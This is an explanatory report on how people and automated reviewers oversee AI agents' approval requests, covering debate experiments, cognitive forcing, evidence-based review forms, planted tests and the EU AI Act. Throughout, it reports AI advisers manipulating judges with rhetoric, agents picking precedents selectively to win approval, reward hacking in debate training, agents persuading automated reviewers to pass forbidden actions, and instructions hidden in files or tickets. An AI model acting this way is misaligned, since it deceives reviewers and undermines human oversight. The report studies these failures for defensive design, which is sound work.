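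When an adviser is usually right, one would expect an opposing argument to help when the adviser is wrong but bring no clear gain overall. The argument reduces people's trust in sound advice as well as bad advice, and sound advice is more common. Rahman's rates can illustrate this for 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. The second row assumes that debate judges are right 70.1% of the time about both harmful and harmless requests and make no allowance for how rare harmful ones are.

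| Invented example | Harmful requests approved (of 50) | Harmless requests refused (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 31 | 153 |
| Two opposing advisers | 15 | 284 |

Debate prevents 16 wrongful approvals but adds 131 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than about eight times the harm of a needless refusal. A reviewer who knew that most requests were harmless would refuse fewer of them, which would reduce needless refusals but probably let more harmful requests through.

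Looking things up did not solve the problem either. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. People became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The half who also received research guidance from the model did no better overall. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A reviewer who reads the agent's rationale first and then searches for customers with similar outages may find support for the discount without looking for reasons to refuse it.

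Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra messages caused mistakes. Much of the original success could have come from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

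That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The finance reviewer is in a better position than a quiz participant because she may know facts the agent doesn't, such as that the customer is about to be sold to a competitor or that the department has spent its discount budget. Knowing such facts could help her more than asking the agent any number of questions.

### Rhetoric in front of an opponent

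Hearing from an opponent does not cancel out persuasive tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate between two AI advisers about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: framing the case early and returning to that frame, using fallacies, adding jargon or writing more. The researchers gave each trick to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others.

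On average, the tricks moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one of six automated judges and pushed none the other way, so the 8.6 points are an estimate for tricks already selected for their effect on automated judges. A model trained against a judge would select its arguments in much the same way.

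Recognizing the manipulation seems to have helped people resist it. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Only 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate identified that side correctly. They were asked about manipulation after giving their verdicts, so some may have identified that side because they already disagreed with it.

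People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An effect of order would matter a lot for approval requests, where the agent nearly always speaks first. But the study used only four stories, with the true side first in two and second in the other two, so the difference could be due to the stories rather than the order.

Participants who explained their verdict by referring to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This fits the maze experiments, in which people did well when they could see the mistake for themselves, but it doesn't prove that directing people to physical evidence would make them more accurate. Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition, so their study can't show whether the same tricks would have worked better without an opponent.

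### Automated judges

A company could also have one model argue against an agent's request and another decide. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming and logic problems whose answers software could check. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version left out the critic. The proposer always defended its own solution, so the complaint about forcing an adviser to lie does not apply.

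Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected stayed about the same. The critic's objections therefore made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, which GPT-4o's arguments did not do for Rahman's judges. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

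The other two pairs gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge summarised the critic's objection without checking it. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the three successful pairs also improved on mathematics.

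Carro's automated judges did less well. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The results may differ partly because the critics in Elasky's experiment could agree with a correct solution, while Carro's debaters always argued for opposite statements.

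Having an opponent also does not help much if the judge can't follow a correct objection or doesn't check it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on logic problems that a Gemini judge had got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw.

### Training models to debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate mainly as a training method. When a model is rewarded for winning approval, a critic is supposed to make it harder for the model to win approval with a bad answer.

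Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human grader. One model learned to play both solver and critic, and a weaker, fixed judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's basic reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was one minus that share. Six accepting votes would give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

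Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer:

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answer. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. This matters for tasks with no answer key, because the developer would not know when to stop training.

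The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, including those the solver had answered correctly. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also prevent a critic from explaining complicated objections. They contrast their results with an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

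A company that trained a critic on its finance reviewer's refusals could run into the same problem. The critic might learn to make every discount sound reckless, just as an agent trained on approvals might learn to make them all sound routine. The reviewer would then hear two persuasive arguments on every request and learn little from either.

### Deciding whether to act

The judges in these experiments chose between two answers, one of which was right, and none were asked to approve an action. A judge who thought an answer 70% likely to be right would naturally choose it, but a reviewer who is 70% sure that an action is safe should often refuse it. To approve the database clean-up in the earlier example, she would need to be more than 99.5% sure that it was safe.

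Debate doesn't give people that kind of certainty. In Carro's experiment, judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time. That is more accurate than the average judge, but far too low for an expensive and irreversible action. For such an action, a debate would help a reviewer more by leading her to a decisive record than by making her more confident.

An opposing adviser would also be wrong much more often than in the experiments. If 95% of an agent's requests are harmless and the opponent must always argue for refusal, it argues for the wrong decision 95% of the time. Reviewers would probably learn to ignore it. A critic that can agree, like Elasky's, avoids this problem. Suppose such a critic objects to 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. A request then has about a 17% chance of being harmful if the critic objects and about a 1.3% chance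 if it agrees, compared with 5% overall. An objection is a good reason to look closely, though most of the requests the critic objects to are still harmless.

An opponent could be particularly useful against a selective appeal to precedent if it can search the same records. In the earlier example of safe and risky actions, three successes picked from 20 past cases left the probability of safety at about 50%. Suppose an opponent looks for three failures in those cases. A risky action would almost certainly have at least three, while a safe one would have at least three only 32% of the time. If the opponent finds three, the probability that the action is safe falls from 50% to about 24%. If it searches honestly and can't find three, the probability rises above 99.9%.

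The opponent's choice of cases can also mislead a reviewer. If she treated the three successes and three failures as a random sample, she would put the probability of safety at about 4%, which is much too low. She would still be better off with a count of all 20 cases.

Many approval decisions depend on values as well as facts. An opponent can use records to show that the customer had one outage, not three, but not to settle how much the company should pay to keep a customer. Kenton and colleagues list judgements about values and trade-offs among the tasks that most need better supervision, but they tested mathematics because they could check the answers. A debate between approving and refusing could also make it harder to see a better option, such as crediting the customer for the outages and leaving the renewal price unchanged.

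Debate also takes time. Rahman's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and at that rate a programmer with 50 permission prompts would spend more than nine hours on them. A finance reviewer with two large discounts to review each week would have time for debate.

A written objection might also give her something to show if she had to justify refusing a discount like the vice president's, and it might make her more willing to act on doubts she already had. These experiments could not measure such benefits.

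## Review procedures that reduce wrongful approvals

The agent has chosen the figure, picked the precedent and written the argument before the discount request reaches the finance reviewer. Most proposals for better review change when the reviewer forms an opinion, what the message contains, who searches the records, or who decides. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly in tasks involving photographs, medical cases and fact-checking, and none of the tests involved an agent citing a past approval.

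### Deciding before seeing the agent's case

A company can have the reviewer look at the facts and record her own decision before she sees the agent's proposal or its reasons. This is a cognitive forcing function, a rule or design that makes people stop and think when they decide.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people answered first and could then change their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

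| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter, though people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the designs must also have kept people from using some good advice. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the averages imply that people answered about 67% of those correctly with the forcing designs and about 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately.

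The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and reviewers who dislike a procedure may look for ways around it.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the effect of having professionals make their own judgment before seeing an AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Diagnosing first took no longer, and its effect on accuracy was mixed. On findings that experts rarely dispute, radiologists who diagnosed first were more accurate when the AI was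 wrong (66%, against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94%, against 96%).

But these radiologists rarely changed a diagnosis once they had recorded it. They made 70 changes, equal to about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. The procedure may work mainly by making people stick to their own opinion, which is a problem if that opinion is poor. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and found that those who overestimated their performance relied too little on an AI's advice.

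*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered first scored 82% and those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about catching bad advice.

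The study did reveal another way the procedure can fail. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had her answers and 3% when it did not. A company should therefore hide the reviewer's first decision from the agent until the agent has submitted its rationale. Otherwise the agent could tailor its rationale to that decision.

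A first decision also gives the reviewer a chance to admit that she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people suspended judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%.

Other kinds of forcing have a weaker record. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics. Warnings during the conversation reduced the share of its recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to each warning showed no detectable difference in how often they followed recommendations compared with people who got no warnings, though with 30 people per group the study could have missed a moderate effect.

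*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an approval request. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task, along with its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions led to less overreliance than questions about what would happen if a step changed, but not to significantly less than no questions at all. The study is inconclusive because its raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, even on which tasks were harder.

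For the discount request, the reviewer should decide before she sees the 20% figure or reads the argument, because people tend to treat a proposed figure as a recommendation.

### Evidence in place of argument

The next change is to include the incident reports and the contract in the request for the reviewer, instead of a paragraph explaining why the customer deserves 20%.

A Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested a similar change with people who checked whether sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts were right on 60.5% of them, while people working alone were right 69.3% of the time.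 People shown only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other form of help significantly improved accuracy.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

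The reasoning and verdicts made people follow the assistant more whether it was right or wrong, much as Bansal's explanations did. The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, so they made people better at telling when it was right.

Evidence also helped people improve the results of an AI that was more accurate than they were. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. When people decided the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they had the quotations. A finance department with one reviewer per request would not get the benefit of a majority vote.

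The advantage did not last into a later round, when people had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence figures made people less accurate. An experienced finance reviewer may therefore gain little from better evidence, and may lose more accuracy from seeing the agent's conclusions than a less experienced reviewer would.

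Studies in other settings offer some support. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to send medical or police help in response to calls about mental health crises. A biased AI's recommendations led them to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources.

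Supplying evidence costs the company some engineering and the reviewer some reading time, and it helps only with questions of fact.

The quotations in Google DeepMind's experiment came from an assistant with no stake in the verdict, but a sales agent trained to win approval could respond to a request for evidence with genuine documents chosen to support its case. Asking for evidence therefore doesn't prevent the selective use of precedents.

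### Letting another system find the comparable cases

The company can have a separate program, rather than the agent, search for past cases. Finance writes the search rule in advance, such as "every request in the past two years for a renewal discount above 10% that cited an outage". The program returns every match, including refused requests and those from customers who left. The reviewer sees the totals first and can open any case.

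Suppose the program finds 16 requests, and finance limited the discount to 10% whenever it refused one:

| Finance's decision | Requests | Customers who then renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed 20% | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Limited the discount to 10% | 10 | 8 (80%) |

The vice president's customer is one of the five who renewed at 20%, so the agent's claim is true. But judging by the table, the larger discount makes little difference to whether customers renew. If this customer's list price is $100,000 a year, the company can expect about $66,700 from offering 20% off (0.833 × $80,000) and $72,000 from offering 10% off (0.8 × $90,000). Counting only next year's revenue, the larger discount would be worthwhile only if it raised the renewal rate to at least 90%.

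These invented figures also show how the procedure can mislead. Sixteen cases are too few to detect a moderate effect. Finance may have saved its larger discounts for the customers most likely to leave, in which case the comparison understates how much the discounts helped. The table gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the precedent, but it doesn't prove that discounts don't work.

A narrow rule for retrieving past cases may return only the vice president's case, and a broad one may mix small accounts with large ones. The program should match cases on fields from the billing and incident systems, because an agent that writes the search text can influence the results. The records also need to show what happened after each approval.

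This procedure rests on inference, because no published experiment appears to compare precedents that an agent chose with a full set that another system retrieved. An agent that cites only successes makes an action's success rate look higher than it is. Chen found that people decided better when they saw similar cases with their correct answers, and in Hossain's requests a monitor supplied the facts. Google DeepMind's result is the closest support from a test of assistance to reviewers, but it concerned quotations about a claim, not past decisions.

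### Supplying an opposing case

A second AI system or a colleague can also argue against the request before the reviewer decides. Debate has helped human judges in some experiments but not in others. If most requests are sound, an opponent who must always object will usually be wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested a simple version of this by showing one group two complete outputs from the assistant, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This prevented overreliance but did not make people more accurate, even when the assistant's own verdict was right. Participants may have ignored both arguments. Together, the two outputs were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

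*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a related proposal by Miller (2023), in which a system gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. For the discount, the options could include the outage credit, which a debate over whether to approve or refuse the discount might miss.

The evidence best supports a short critique. A critic searches the same records as the agent and reports at most one or two facts that count against the request, with links to them. It can also report that it found nothing. The main drawback is needless refusals, so the company should count how often the critic objects to requests that turn out to be sound.

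### Fewer requests and planted tests

The procedures above don't help if the reviewer has stopped reading the requests. The company can reduce the number of requests by automatically allowing harmless or reversible actions and blocking forbidden ones. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review the edits later and undo them. Anthropic has also added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

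Reviewers who get fewer requests have more time for each. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong AI advice more often, but it appeared to move them further towards that advice when they did. Cases of pure automation bias were rare (about 7%), so the study could easily have missed an effect on how often they occurred.

Filtering can fail by hiding something important. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that having AI systems withhold advice when they were unsure reduced the overall harm to clinicians' decisions but led clinicians to miss more problems (false negatives). A reviewer might similarly assume that any action the software lets through is safe.

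The company can also plant harmful requests to check whether its reviewers still notice problems, but one reviewer may get too few of these tests for a precise measurement. If one request in 50 is a test, a finance reviewer with two requests a week gets about two tests a year, far too few to estimate a detection rate. A programmer with 50 prompts a day gets about 20 tests a month. If she catches 12 of them, her detection rate is 60%, give or take about 21 percentage points. Pooling results from ten such programmers reduces the margin to about seven points.

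If the company ran 200 tests and cited an earlier approval in half of them, it could also estimate how much such citations change the detection rate, to within about 14 percentage points.

Planted requests can also make careful review worth the effort. In the earlier calculation, if the agent was wrong 0.1% of the time, a reviewer needed a bonus of at least $625 to make checking worthwhile. If another 1% of requests are planted errors that count towards the bonus, the required amount falls to about $57. This calculation has not been tested, and it assumes that reviewers know some requests are planted but cannot tell which.

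Requests planted to test reviewers need to resemble real ones, including in the quality of their rationales. If reviewers can tell the difference, the company will measure how well they spot tests. Planted requests can also damage trust if managers use them to punish reviewers for missing information that the interface hid.

### An automated reviewer that does not see the argument

The last procedure replaces the human reviewer with an automated one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Software removes the agent's own messages and the results of its earlier actions from the reviewer's input.

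Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In one of its examples, the agent appeals to precedent by saying an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. In *Persuade Me If You Can*, a 2025 test, an automated reviewer approved forbidden actions 43% of the time when the agent could justify them, compared with 7% when it could not. Removing the results of earlier actions instead protects against instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page.

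Anthropic also varied what it showed the automated reviewer. Including the agent's messages and the results made the reviewer worse at catching harmful actions from real sessions. When it was shown only the proposed actions, it let the fewest harmful ones through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding this material deprives the automated reviewer of some useful information. For example, if an agent asks to cancel a job by a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this loss in return for better protection against attacks.

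In Anthropic's tests, the automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the wrongful approvals that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Sometimes it treated the approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. An earlier approval can therefore mislead an automated reviewer even when the agent doesn't mention it, because it remains in the record of what the user said. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

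An automated finance reviewer built this way would see the 10% cap and the request for 20%, but not the outages, so it would probably refuse every legitimate exception. The company could let it read the incident log directly, as long as the agent can't edit the log. Letting it read the customer's support ticket is riskier, because an outsider wrote the ticket and could have included instructions to the automated reviewer.

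Such a system also needs a way to reach a person. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

### The discount request, rewritten

The finance reviewer handles only two large discounts a week, so she has time for a longer form. It could look like this, with the facts invented:

| Step | What the form shows or asks | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | List price $100,000 a year. Discounts above 10% need an exception for service failures. Three outages, nine hours in total (linked reports). The company has already paid credits for two of them (linked invoices). | Tested on fact-checking |
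| 2. Comparable cases | 16 requests. At 20% off, 5 of 6 customers renewed. At 10% off, 8 of 10 renewed. The search rule and all 16 records are one click away. | Inferred |
| 3. First decision | "What discount would you allow?" She enters a figure or chooses "I need more information". The agent cannot see her answer. | Tested, with mixed results |
| 4. Proposal | The agent requests 20% and cites the vice president's approval (linked record). | Tested only as part of deciding first |
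| 5. Objection | The vice president took 20% off one month's bill, not the whole contract. | Tested, with mixed results |
| 6. Final decision | Approve 20%, approve another figure, refuse, or ask for more information. | Inferred |

The original message mentioned neither the credits nor the customers who renewed at 10%. The agent can still cite its precedent, but the reviewer now reads it after she has seen the totals and chosen a figure, and it appears next to the fact that most weakens it.

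All the choices in the last step of a review should take equal effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A form that requires a written explanation to refuse but only one click to approve favours approval.

Nobody has tested the whole form. Steps that help separately may not help more when combined, and Ghosh's participants gained no clear benefit from answering both kinds of question about a plan. The form would also be impractical for a programmer who gets 50 approval requests a day. Fewer requests and an automated reviewer would suit her better, with a form like this only for actions she can't undo.

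### Article 14 and the problem of blame

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a weak protection, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusions about training and instructions. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 does require at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

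As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The Act's current text gives the dates that apply to Article 14. Using an agent for a business customer's discount is probably not high-risk, but using one to assess whether a person can afford a larger credit limit, as in Neo4j's bank demonstration, probably is.

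*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that such rules can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Yet the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose them to the staff who operate them. Passi and Singh similarly warn that users of AI agents can become "liability sponges" who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. For example, the finance reviewer could be blamed for an approval even if the agent hid the credits already paid to the customer.

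One objection to the evidence against human reviewers is that too much of it comes from people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of those nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. This suggests that the finance reviewer may be less prone to automation bias, but the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram advice were experts too.

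Google DeepMind found that people improved on an AI more accurate than they were when they received the uncertain cases and good evidence. Human review can add protection, but that depends on which cases reviewers get and what they see. A law that only requires a human reviewer doesn't ensure that the reviewer gets the right cases or good evidence.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they rely on it. He doesn't propose simply removing human reviewers. Planted requests would supply some of the evidence that oversight works. Passi and Singh recommend that the companies that build agents share responsibility with those that deploy them, and that reviewers get the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

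A company can also assign blame more fairly by storing exactly what the reviewer saw, including the search rule, and what she first decided. If the discount later proves unjustified, an investigator can check whether she ignored the credits or never had a chance to see them.
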